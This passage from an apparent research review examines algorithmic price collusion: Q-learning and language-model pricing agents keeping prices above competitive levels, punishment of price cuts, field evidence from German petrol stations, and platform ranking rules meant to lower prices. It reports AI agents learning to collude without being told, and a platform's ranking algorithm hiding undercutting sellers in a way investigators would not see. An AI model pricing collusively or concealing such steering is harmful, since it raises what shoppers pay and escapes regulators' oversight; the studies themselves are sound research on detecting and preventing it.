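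The sellers were Q-learning agents that chose among 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each agent remembered both prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept a separate estimate for each price in each situation, or 3,375 in total. The agents updated these estimates with the formula given earlier, except that max Q now means the highest estimate for the situation the agent will face in the next round. This memory lets an agent learn conditional strategies, such as charging 1.78 if both charged 1.78 last time and 1.54 if its rival charged less.

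The discount factor γ was 0.95. The agents started by choosing prices at random and did so less often over time. In the main experiment, about two-thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 rounds and fewer than 2% after a million. A session ended once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the rate at which random choices declined.

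They measured the results by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. It averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 for all the combinations and 0.85 in the main experiment, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per seller.

In little more than a quarter of sessions, the agents reached this profit by both settling on the same constant price. In others, they settled on two different prices or moved through a short cycle of prices.

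### One forced price cut

To find out why neither agent undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues took pairs that had finished learning and forced one agent to lower its price for one round. Both agents then went back to following their learned strategies.

Suppose both agents have settled on a price of 1.78, and one is forced to cut its price to 1.66 for one round. In the next round, its rival cuts to about 1.54 on average. The first agent, now free to choose its own price, also cuts further, to about 1.58. Both prices then rise, and in most cases they return to their old level within five to seven rounds.

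The algorithms respond in much the same way whatever the size of the price cut. If the agent is forced down only to 1.74, its rival still drops to about 1.54, and the agent itself goes to about 1.55. Calvano and colleagues argue that this further drop looks like punishment, because there would be no reason for prices to fall further first if they were simply drifting back to their resting point.

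The forced cut lowered the agent's discounted profits by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The punishment is milder than the permanent one in the earlier example of two bidders who both bid 2. Prices stay above 1.47, and the agents later raise them again. Calvano and colleagues never saw an agent learn to punish forever. They explain that agents that experiment will sooner or later undercut by accident, and a pair that punished forever would then be stuck at low prices.

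Two further tests support this reading. Agents without a memory can't punish, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the agents cared little about the future (γ = 0.35), the profit gain fell to 0.16. About 0.12 of that could come from the price grid alone, because the exact competitive price wasn't on it and the agents may have had to round up.

### Twenty-four years of practice

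The most obvious objection is that the agents learn very slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, they needed 850,000 rounds on average. If a seller updates its price every 15 minutes, as on Amazon, that would take about 24 years.

Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale of learning is an open issue, but they argue that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete. They add that millions of rounds can fit into days or even hours on financial markets, and that more advanced algorithms can learn faster because they use the results from one price to update their estimates for similar prices.

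A firm could also train its agent in a simulation before using it, but the agent would then face a competitor it hadn't trained with. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what the agents had learned worked only with their old partner. The profit gain then recovered to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, put this recovery at roughly 40,000 rounds, or about 14 months at Amazon's pace, which is slow but within the lifetime of a product.

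### Punishment or poor exploration?

Agents can keep prices high without having learned to punish each other. Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by Waltman and Kaymak in which agents held back output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory and no interest in the future. Such agents can't be deterring each other, so they must have failed to find a more profitable strategy.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies how pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high. Its agents don't know they have a rival. They choose between a high and a low price and track only what each price has earned them. Suppose each agent earns 0.6 when both charge the high price and 0.3 when both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The low price is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns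 an agent more whichever price its rival charges.

If both agents run the same program and it contains no randomness, they choose the same price in every round. Each finds that the high price earns 0.6 and the low price 0.3, so both settle on the high price and never discover that undercutting the other earns 1. If the agents instead choose independently at random, picking each price with equal probability, the low price earns 0.65 on average and the high price 0.3, so the agents can learn to undercut.

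Douglas and colleagues call the degree to which the two agents' choices coincide "synchronicity", and they derive three results from it. Agents that never stop experimenting at random don't keep prices high in the long run. Identical agents with no randomness always end up at the high price. If exploration fades out over time, the result depends partly on chance. (The spontaneous coupling described earlier also relies on choices that coincide, though there the agents keep experimenting.)

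*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites studies by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues in which algorithms set seemingly collusive prices because they explored too little.

The objection could also apply to Calvano and colleagues' experiment, because exploration fades out there too. But their agents without a memory explored in the same way and priced almost competitively. Up to a point, more exploration also tended to raise the profit gain. In about half of the sessions in the main experiment, each agent's strategy was an exact best response to the other's, and on average an agent gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit. Poor exploration is therefore not a good explanation for the high prices in this experiment, though it may well explain those in other simulations.

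However, the punishments are not fully rational. A threat is credible only if the punisher would still benefit from carrying it out when the time comes. Luo and colleagues trained agents in a similar way and found no credible threats among them. Calvano and colleagues report that their agents very rarely play optimally in every situation they might face, though the average loss was less than 2%. A firm that understood its rival's program might therefore be able to defy its threats, but in Calvano and colleagues' market it would gain little by doing so.

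Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Which remedies work depends on what keeps prices high, even though customers pay the same either way. Banning programs that react to rivals' prices would stop agents from punishing each other, but it wouldn't affect the agents that Douglas and colleagues study, which never see those prices. Making those agents experiment at random forever would help, but firms would resist because a program earns less if it never stops making random choices.

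### Would firms choose programs that collude?

In every session of the main experiment, both sellers used the same algorithm with the same settings. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that competing firms choosing separately wouldn't make that choice. They model the choice as a game in which two designers each pick the settings for a Q-learning agent. The agents play 40,000 rounds, and the designers are each scored on their own agent's average profit over all the rounds, including the ones it spent learning.

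The agents charged whole-number prices from 0 to 6, units cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller made all the sales. Under these rules, the competitive price is 0 or 1 and the monopoly price is 3. Each designer could choose from ten learning rates, ten discount factors and ten exploration rates, which gives 1,000 combinations. Carissimo and colleagues simulated each of the one million pairs of combinations 40 times.

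In the only equilibrium, both designers picked a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of 0.278. Agents with these settings care little about the future and choose more than a quarter of their prices at random. Their prices fluctuate and average only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require the designers to coordinate their settings. They call this coordination "orchestration" and regard it as explicit collusion.

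That conclusion depends on the available settings, which included only fixed exploration rates, whereas exploration faded out in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. It also seems unlikely that a retailer would set a quarter of its prices at random year after year. Carissimo and colleagues say the biggest limitation is that nobody outside the firms knows which algorithms they use.

To study firms that train their agents before competing, Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the resulting strategies by how well they colluded and how well they resisted exploitation by a rival. Each firm then chose a type of strategy and how fast its agent would keep adapting. The agent played 10,000 rounds against one it had not trained with, equivalent to about three months of updates at 15-minute intervals.

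When both firms had a unit cost of 1, collusion persisted. In one equilibrium, both firms chose agents that had colluded in training and adapted quickly, and the profit gain was about 0.7. In another, the firms mixed several types of agent, and the profit gain was about 0.5. Agents that had trained together had a profit gain above 0.8.

When one firm's cost was 0.8 instead of 1, collusion broke down. The lower-cost firm had more to gain from undercutting, so it did best with an agent that priced competitively and hardly adapted. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 0.76 with an even larger cost gap, but they gave both sellers the same settings instead of letting each choose its own.

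The two studies of firms' choices disagree mainly about whether to count the money an agent loses while learning. Carissimo and colleagues count every unprofitable experiment against the agent's designer, which favors agents that earn money quickly. Luo and colleagues assume training costs nothing, so an agent can enter the market with a collusive strategy it would never have had time to learn there. Simulated training costs a real firm little, but it helps only if the simulation resembles the market the agent will enter.

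### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether any of this happens in real markets. The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu. Pricing software had become widely available, but no public record showed which stations used it. The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden, lasting shifts in a station's pricing, such as more frequent price changes and quicker responses to rivals.

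According to Lee's summary of the results, margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost, rose in areas with two competing stations after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. Software can also raise profits in harmless ways, such as by predicting demand better, but a station would get that benefit whether or not its neighbor had the software. A rise that appears only when both stations adopt it therefore suggests that the programs' effect on each other matters.

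The study can't show how the programs set prices. They may have learned to punish price cuts, or followed a fixed rule such as matching the nearest rival's price. If both stations bought their software from the same supplier, the supplier could have designed it to keep prices up. The researchers also had to infer which stations had adopted the software, so they may have misclassified some. Stations chose whether and when to adopt, and may have done so where margins were about to rise anyway. The researchers tried to correct for this by using decisions made at the brands' headquarters.

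Software can also raise prices without any learning. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when some could change prices faster than others. Field data showing only higher prices would fit this explanation and tacit collusion equally well.

### Language models in the same market

Language model agents need far less practice to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market. In each round, each agent read the recent prices and profits and short notes it had written to itself. The researchers prompted it to maximize long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level.

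Seemingly harmless wording in the prompt affected how high the agents set prices. Prices were higher when the prompt told agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability than when it reminded them that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units. The agents often wrote in their notes about concerns over starting a price war, which may explain the difference, although a model's stated reasons are not necessarily the ones that produced its choice.

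Newer models don't always reproduce the result. Luo and colleagues used a similar prompt with GPT-5-mini and found that it mostly charged the competitive price, unless the market started at collusive prices. They couldn't rerun the original experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models.

Past experience also affected how the agents priced. Luo and colleagues gave some copies of GPT-5-mini a record of earlier games against a partner that cooperated but retaliated. When those copies then played each other in a market with four permitted prices, they earned almost the full monopoly profit. After a long spell of competition, one version restored high prices by repeatedly offering to cooperate. A firm that gives its agent a record of profitable past pricing could therefore encourage collusion without meaning to.

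### When sellers run different models

Rival shops may well buy pricing tools that run on different companies' models. Lee tested this case in a version of the same market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano or DeepSeek's Flash model. Each was its provider's cheapest model, with reasoning set as low as possible.

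Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the profit gain over the last 50 rounds. A run counted as stable if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

| Models running the four sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Stable runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
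| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Profit gain can be low even when prices are high. The GPT sellers earned less than the competitive profit because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many shoppers bought nothing. Prices were also too high in four of the 20 Gemini runs, where all the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this in their notes as stable cooperation.

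Lee traces most of the differences to the models' opening prices and when they stop adjusting them. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and in most markets prices then fell for up to 30 rounds. After that, Gemini and Claude rarely changed their prices, so the market stayed at the level it had reached. DeepSeek kept cutting for longer, and GPT never settled on a price. At one update every 15 minutes, 30 rounds take less than eight hours, so the objection about learning time doesn't apply to these agents.

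The high prices don't seem to depend on punishment either. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut a seller by at least a cent, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. The Q-learning agents, by contrast, responded to even a small forced cut with a price war. Many of the undercuts in Lee's markets may have been too small to be worth responding to, so a forced cut like the one Calvano and colleagues used would be a better test. But a firm that noticed how rarely these sellers respond could profit by undercutting them.

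In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. The profit gain was 0.59 for the Gemini sellers and 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers. Gemini kept the market's prices up, and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that gained relatively little.

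Mixing models did not reliably make the market more competitive. The average profit gain was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues of a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. In that study, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

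The ranking of the models will soon be out of date, and larger models or models given more room to reason may behave differently. All the sellers used a prompt adapted from the wording that produced the higher prices in the GPT-4 experiment. Lee did not vary this prompt, so it may account for some of the profit gain in the Claude and Gemini markets.

### Which features of the market matter?

Calvano and colleagues kept the learning settings of their main experiment fixed and changed the market in several ways.

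| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers with equal costs | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| Large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Identical products | above 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

None of these changes brought the profit gain close to zero. The number of sellers and their random entry and exit had the largest effects, but part of each effect comes from the algorithm. With four sellers, an agent's table grows from 3,375 entries to more than 750,000, so the agent learns much less from the same amount of exploration. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, the profit gain rose from 0.64 to about 0.75.

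Adding sellers also increases the short-term gain from undercutting. In the two-seller market, a seller can raise its profit for one round by about 23% by undercutting the monopoly price. With four sellers, Lee's figures imply a gain of about 70%. This should make high prices harder to sustain, and it probably does when agents explore enough to find the more profitable price. But four Claude sellers or four Gemini sellers still earned most of the monopoly profit, because they largely stopped trying new prices.

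Unequal costs had a small effect when both firms used the same algorithm settings and a large one when each firm chose its own. Luo and colleagues also found less collusion when both firms had a cost of 0.8 instead of 1, because a lower cost makes undercutting more profitable.

The range of permitted prices may matter more for language models than for Q-learning agents. In Luo and colleagues' two-seller market, GPT-5-nano mostly chose the competitive price right away. In Lee's market, the same model's prices drifted far above the monopoly price. The experiments differed in several ways, including the number of sellers and the range of permitted prices. Luo and colleagues allowed only four prices, from one step below the competitive price up to the monopoly price, while Lee allowed anything from 0 to 5. A price ceiling would have prevented the worst outcomes in Lee's markets, although it could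 give the sellers an obvious price to settle on.

A platform decides which sellers shoppers see first, and so how much a seller gains by cutting its price, though it usually can't choose its sellers' costs or their software.

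## Can a platform lower prices through the way it ranks sellers?

A price cut wins customers only if they see it, and shoppers on a large marketplace see a small part of what is for sale. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) cites an estimate that only 10% of Amazon's shoppers look at the second page of results.

In Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market, every shopper saw both products. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied what happens when the platform gives extra exposure to sellers that cut their prices. The figures below come from the paper's 2020 version, which has the same title.

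### Two rules for showing sellers

Under the simple rule, which the paper calls price-directed prominence, the platform shows shoppers only the cheapest sellers and breaks ties at random. The platform decides how many sellers to show, and when there are two, it shows one.

The dynamic rule also shows one seller. But a seller that wins the position with the lowest price keeps it in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount, the "advantage".

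Two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, maximize their joint profit by both charging 1.93 if the platform shows both products, or 1.80 if it shows one at a time. When only one is shown, the displayed seller earns 0.552 a round, and each seller is displayed half the time, so each averages 0.276. The table shows what happens to a seller that departs from the joint-profit price, with a small cut when one product is shown or a cut to 1.66 when both are.

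| Display rule | Profit per round at the shared high price | Profit in the round of the cut | Profit per round in the price war that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers shown | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Simple rule | 0.276 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Dynamic rule, advantage of 0.30 | 0.276 | 0.55 | 0.283 |

The simple rule makes the price cut far more tempting, because the cut doubles the seller's profit for a round instead of raising it by about a fifth. But the punishment is also harsher, because a rival can drive the price down to cost, where neither seller makes a profit. If the platform shows both products, each seller keeps some shoppers who prefer its product, so both still profit even in a price war at 1.47. Overall, sellers can sustain the high price under the simple rule if their discount factor is at least 0.5, compared with about 0.4 when the platform shows both products. Sellers that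 update their prices many times a day care almost as much about the next round as about this one, so either condition is easy to meet.

The dynamic rule removes the punishment for cutting prices. After the cut, the seller can lower its price to 1.30 and keep it there. A rival would have to charge less than 1.00 to take the position, and would lose money on every sale. At 1.30 the seller earns 0.283 a round, slightly more than it earned by colluding. The cut therefore raises its profit immediately and in every later round, so even a patient seller has reason to make it.

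Both sellers can work this out, so each tries to cut its price first to win the protected position, and they bid the price down. Johnson and colleagues proved that if the advantage is large enough, the price equals cost in every round of any equilibrium without randomized prices, however patient the sellers are. If the advantage were 0.20 instead of 0.30, the protected seller could earn only about 0.19 a round, and sellers with a discount factor above roughly 0.77 could collude again.

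### What shoppers lose in choice

Hiding sellers has a cost, because some shoppers would have preferred the hidden product. Consumer surplus, the value shoppers get from their purchases minus what they pay, takes both price and choice into account. The demand formula gives these averages per shopper:

| How the sellers behave | Both products shown | One product shown |
|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.72 (price 1.47) | 1.00 (price 1.00) |
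| They collude fully | 0.33 (price 1.93) | 0.29 (price 1.80) |

The simple rule therefore helps shoppers when sellers already compete but harms them when sellers collude, which is when shoppers most need help. This pattern holds more generally in Johnson and colleagues' model. When sellers compete, the simple rule raises consumer surplus if the platform shows more than about 37% of them. If sellers keep colluding, hiding any of them lowers consumer surplus, because the price falls too little to make up for the lost choice.

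### How Q-learning sellers responded

Johnson and colleagues then tested both rules on Q-learning agents much like those of Calvano and colleagues. The platform showed some shoppers only one seller and the rest both products. Without any rule, the agents charged 1.68 on average. Johnson and colleagues also simulated a market in which the products were close substitutes. The agents there charged 1.74, while the competitive price was 1.10.

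| Products | Rule | Shoppers steered | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | Simple | 100% | −7% | −7% |
| Distinct | Dynamic | 96% | −18% | +25% |
| Close substitutes | Simple | 100% | −8% | +35% |
| Close substitutes | Dynamic | 99% | −15% | +75% |

The dynamic rule's figures are for the share of steered shoppers that worked best, so they somewhat overstate its usual benefit. In a broader test, the platform steered 70% of shoppers across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. With two distinct products, the simple rule raised consumer surplus in 13% of the combinations and the dynamic rule in 68%. With three sellers, the figures were 0% and 98%. With two close substitutes, the rules helped about equally often (83% and 80%), though the dynamic rule's gains were larger.

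The simple rule also worked better when the agents were less patient. At a discount factor of 0.85 instead of 0.95, it raised consumer surplus for distinct products as long as the platform steered at least 73% of shoppers, which fits the theory. The theory doesn't account for the 35% gain for close substitutes, where full collusion should have survived, but the Q-learning agents didn't collude perfectly even without the rule.

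According to the 2023 version, algorithms can get around simpler rules by rotating demand among sellers so that they share the profits. The dynamic rule disrupts this because the seller that holds the position can keep it.

The dynamic rule has weaknesses too. When the platform steered every shopper, prices jumped back up. The seller without the position then sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so those prices all earned the same and the values in its table did not favor lower ones. Letting a few shoppers see both products solved this, because each price cut then brought in at least a little money. Too large an advantage caused a similar problem.

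Part of the trouble was that the agents remembered prices but not which seller held the position, and the best price depends on both. When Johnson and colleagues added the position holder to the agents' memory, the best gain for distinct products rose from 25% to 50%. They suggest that a platform should explain its rule to the people who write sellers' software.

Both rules reward only low prices, so a real marketplace would also have to guard against sellers that cut quality along with price. The advantage that protects a price-cutter from punishment also protects it from a new seller whose costs are only slightly lower.

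### Letting the platform learn its own rule

A platform can train an algorithm to find a display rule instead of writing one. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) treated this as a leader-follower game. The platform leads by committing to a display rule, and the sellers follow by learning to price under it.

A strict rule may do little at first and lower prices only after sellers have adapted, so a rule's immediate effect is a poor guide to its final one. Brero and colleagues therefore let the Q-learning sellers practice for 50,000 rounds under each rule before scoring the rule on consumer surplus over another 30 rounds. The platform's algorithm then adjusted its rule according to the score, the sellers started learning from scratch, and the cycle repeated.

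The platform could choose among threshold rules, which show every seller whose price is at or below a cutoff. The cutoff can be fixed or depend on sellers' current prices. A threshold can reward low prices without reducing choice, unlike Johnson and colleagues' rules with two sellers.

In a version of the two-seller market with only five permitted prices, the learned rules beat both hand-written ones. Consumer surplus came close to its maximum of about 0.94, and shoppers saw both sellers. When the platform instead received its score every round, while the sellers were still adapting, it did no better than the dynamic rule. The leader-follower setup therefore seems to matter more than simply using learning.

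By the demand formula, a surplus of 0.94 means that both sellers charged about 1.24, well below the 1.47 they would charge in one-shot competition without a rule. The learned threshold acts as a price cap, since a seller who charges more than the threshold sells nothing. Setting any price cap requires knowing roughly what the product costs to supply. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' cost from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67 after training, the fixed threshold performed very badly. A threshold that varied with current prices performed much better, provided that the sellers had quoted random prices 40% of the time while the platform's algorithm was scored. Johnson and colleagues' rules need no estimate of costs because they compare sellers only with each other.

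The algorithm also learned successfully without access to the sellers' private tables, a setting that Brero and colleagues call "in the wild". But the training was still simulated and took 50 million rounds, which would last more than 1,400 years on a marketplace where sellers update prices every 15 minutes. A platform would have to train its rule against simulated sellers and hope that real ones respond similarly.

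Platforms can influence prices in ways other than display, such as by deciding whether an agent keeps trading with the same partner. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) found in a randomized experiment that keeping the same partner led agents to learn higher prices.

### Would a platform want lower prices?

A platform that charges a fixed fee per item usually gains when prices fall, because shoppers buy more, but one that takes a percentage of sales may lose. In the settings that Johnson and colleagues report, both rules reduced sales revenue per shopper, so a platform paid by percentage could gain only if better deals attracted more shoppers. Under the dynamic rule, each 1% rise in consumer surplus would have to bring in about 0.3% more shoppers for such a platform to break even if the products were close substitutes, and 2% more if they were distinct. A platform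 paid per item would need increases of only about 0.05% and 0.27%, respectively.

Courthoud tested these incentives by giving the platform a Q-learning algorithm of its own. The algorithm took the two sellers' prices as input and chose whether to show one seller or both. Its only reward was the platform's fees.

When the platform took half of the sellers' profits, its algorithm learned to hide a seller that undercut a high price. That seller lost money immediately instead of gaining for one round, and prices returned to their old level sooner. Prices also settled closer to the monopoly price than they did without the platform, and varied less from run to run. When the platform instead charged about 0.2 per item, its algorithm hid sellers that raised their prices above the competitive level but not those that undercut, and prices stayed much closer to that level.

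A fee of 10% of profits had the same effect as a fee of 90%. In both cases the algorithm stopped hiding sellers once prices had settled, because the sellers had learned what would happen if they deviated. An investigator who looked only at which sellers appeared on the site would find nothing wrong. Courthoud deliberately made hiding a seller unprofitable within any single round, so the platform could profit from it only through its effect on later prices.

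Marketplaces more often take a share of revenue, typically 15% on Amazon. Courthoud left this case out of the main comparison because it falls between the other two. In the two-seller market, revenue per shopper peaks when both sellers charge about 1.73, roughly halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. A platform paid this way would want to keep sellers from charging the monopoly price but would have no reason to push them down to the competitive one.

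Courthoud also let the platform own one of the two sellers. The platform's ranking algorithm then hid the independent seller whenever it undercut the platform's own product. Both prices ended up high, but the platform's was slightly lower, so the platform made most of the sales. As before, the hiding happened during learning and wasn't visible afterwards. When the fee was a share of profits, the ranking algorithm treated the sellers equally if it was made to act as though both paid the fee. With a per-item fee, some bias remained because the platform's own seller didn't actually pay the fee and could charge less.

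### When colluding sellers charge less

Platforms such as Amazon also let sellers bid for sponsored positions near the top of the results, which adds to the cost of each sale. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) had two Q-learning agents each set a seller's price and advertising bid. Under some conditions, the agents charged less than fully competitive sellers would.

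In the model, one sponsored position sits above the ordinary listings. Impatient shoppers consider only the sponsored product, while the rest also consider the ordinary listings. When more shoppers are impatient, the position is worth more, so competing sellers bid more for it and raise their prices to cover the expense. Bids reached 0.24 a click, and a sale took two clicks on average, so advertising could add almost 0.5 to the cost of a product that cost 1 to make.

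Sellers who colluded perfectly would bid next to nothing, because one of them gets the position anyway and each would have it half the time. They would also lower their price as the share of impatient shoppers grew, for the same reason that the monopoly price fell from 1.93 to 1.80 when the platform showed one product at a time. Zhao and Berman proved that when enough shoppers are impatient, even the fully collusive price is lower than the competitive one.

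The Q-learning agents followed this pattern. With no impatient shoppers, they charged 1.70 when the competitive price was 1.47. When most shoppers were impatient, they learned to bid low, and their prices fell below the competitive level. Shoppers and sellers gained, mostly at the expense of the platform's advertising revenue, although higher sales brought in more commission. Raising the minimum bid didn't help the platform, because the agents shaded their bids even more. Raising the commission recovered some money, and prices stayed below the competitive level.

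These prices are low only compared with those in a market where sellers spend heavily on advertising. Collusion helps shoppers here because it prevents a bidding war over ads that would raise prices. Without advertising, competing sellers would charge the same as perfect colluders if every shopper were impatient, and less if some were patient.

Zhao and Berman looked for the same pattern on Amazon, recording results for 2,382 search terms from April 2024 to April 2025. Heavier use of pricing algorithms was associated with higher prices where shoppers searched widely and with lower prices where they looked at few products. This agrees with the model, but it is a correlation across markets, not an experimental result. Zhao and Berman also couldn't see which sellers used algorithms. They counted a seller as using one if its price moved closely enough with the market average, which could also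 happen when sellers' costs rise and fall together.

### Rankings that AI shoppers read

An AI agent that shops on a customer's behalf may choose from a list that the platform has ordered, and such agents tend to favor products near the top. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated how a platform and its sellers might learn to respond to this tendency. Six sellers competed through payments for position and the wording of their product descriptions. The platform decided how much weight its ranking gave to quality and to payments, and could add endorsement badges and decoy products.

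The table compares the results with a fair market, in which the platform ranked by quality and sellers didn't manipulate their descriptions.

| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | −37.1% |

The joint loss is more than twice the 17.4% that the two separate effects add up to, because each side's learning makes the other's more harmful. When position goes to the highest bidder, a poor product can buy the top place, where its description has the most influence. If the platform ranks by quality instead, the best sellers earn the most and can spend more on persuasive descriptions, which steer the agent towards good products.

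Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion because it links a platform with its sellers instead of linking rivals. Each party does what earns it the most whatever the others do, so nobody has to give up an immediate gain for later ones. The collusion doesn't depend on threats or retaliation, so rules that make punishment harder would not help.

Seller manipulation benefited shoppers when payments had a weight of up to 0.67 in the ranking, but harmed them badly when the weight was 1. Affonso describes this as an on-off switch, but tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the harm may set in gradually. The AI shopper was a formula rather than a language model, though its preference for top positions matched measurements of real models, such as a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Position bias alone produced most of the harm, so these results would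 weaken considerably if newer models lost that bias.

### When the shopper's agent does the ranking

A shopper's agent might also search across sites and make its own list, which would reduce the platform's control over ranking. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that such agents could intensify competition because they can search with less effort and may know more about the available products. It also warns that they could influence prices by recommending products selectively.

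*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows that even an agent that ranks products accurately can raise prices. The paper's theoretical model has three products of high, middle and low quality. A platform hosts two of them, and without AI, shoppers see only those two. Shoppers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. An AI "assistant" can reach all three products and shortlists the best two for each shopper, who makes the final choice. An AI "agent" picks the best one, and the shopper only approves the purchase.

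If the platform hosts the high- and low-quality products, the assistant adds the middle one as a competitor, and both hosted prices fall. If it hosts the high- and middle-quality products, the assistant can cause both prices to rise. The middle product appears next to the better one for shoppers who care a lot about quality and next to the cheaper one for shoppers who don't. Its seller can charge only one price, so a cut to win the second group would also reduce what it earns from the first. The seller may instead keep its price high and give up the second group.

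The agent can also raise prices with this pair of products. It gives full weight to the difference in quality, while shoppers without AI pay too little attention to it, which limits what the better seller can charge. Among the AI designs, no other combination earns the platform more than an agent with this pair. But the platform may still earn less than it would without AI, because some purchases go to the seller it doesn't host, which pays it no commission.

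The assistant can harm a shopper even while prices fall. Someone who used to buy the high-quality product may now see it beside the middle one, notice the price gap, and switch to the middle one even though it is worse value for them. The assistant ranked both products correctly, but its ranking didn't account for how the shopper would compare them.

These are equilibrium calculations, which assume that sellers know the rules and respond perfectly. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) instead simulates sellers that adapt. Language models played 200 car renters, assistants for half of those renters, and six rental firms, each with a pricing tool. The firms advertised a low daily rate and made up the difference with two fees, one of which an assistant could cancel online.

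While the firms' terms stayed fixed, renters with an assistant that could cancel the fee spent $13.70 less per day. Once the firms could adapt, the saving fell to $8.70. They raised their daily rates by $4.40 on average and cut their fees, recovering about half of the fee revenue they had lost. A simpler model, with programmed renters and firms, had predicted that these changes would cost renters without assistants $3.60 more per day. In the language model market, the increase was $0.40, too small to distinguish from zero, partly because firms that dropped the fee dropped it for everyone.

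The assistants helped more by acting on offers than by finding better ones. The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, far more often than real people do, but canceled the fee in time on only 36% of rentals. With an assistant that could cancel it for them, that share rose to 97%. Real renters who never read the terms might gain in different ways.

### What has run on a live marketplace

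None of these studies tested a display rule on a real marketplace. The Amazon data come closest, but Zhao and Berman compared markets as they were and had no control over the ranking. On the buyers' side, Huang and Xiao cite a randomized experiment in a field marketplace, where a shopping tool that showed the full price removed most of the overcharge from hidden fees. The experiment measured the effect on the tool's users but did not test how sellers would adapt if many shoppers had one.

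Simulations of AI buyers also often leave out seller learning. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) tests AI buyers against sellers with complicated prices, but it calculates the sellers' best strategies and states that it does not observe sellers learning or colluding.

A platform could test the dynamic rule by applying it to randomly chosen product categories and comparing prices there with prices in the other categories. The test would have to run long enough for sellers' software to adapt, and it would have to track quality as well as price, because the simulated sellers could not lower the quality of their products. Only the platform can run such a test, and a platform that takes a percentage of sales might lose revenue during it.

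## Does trading in batches stop the race for speed?

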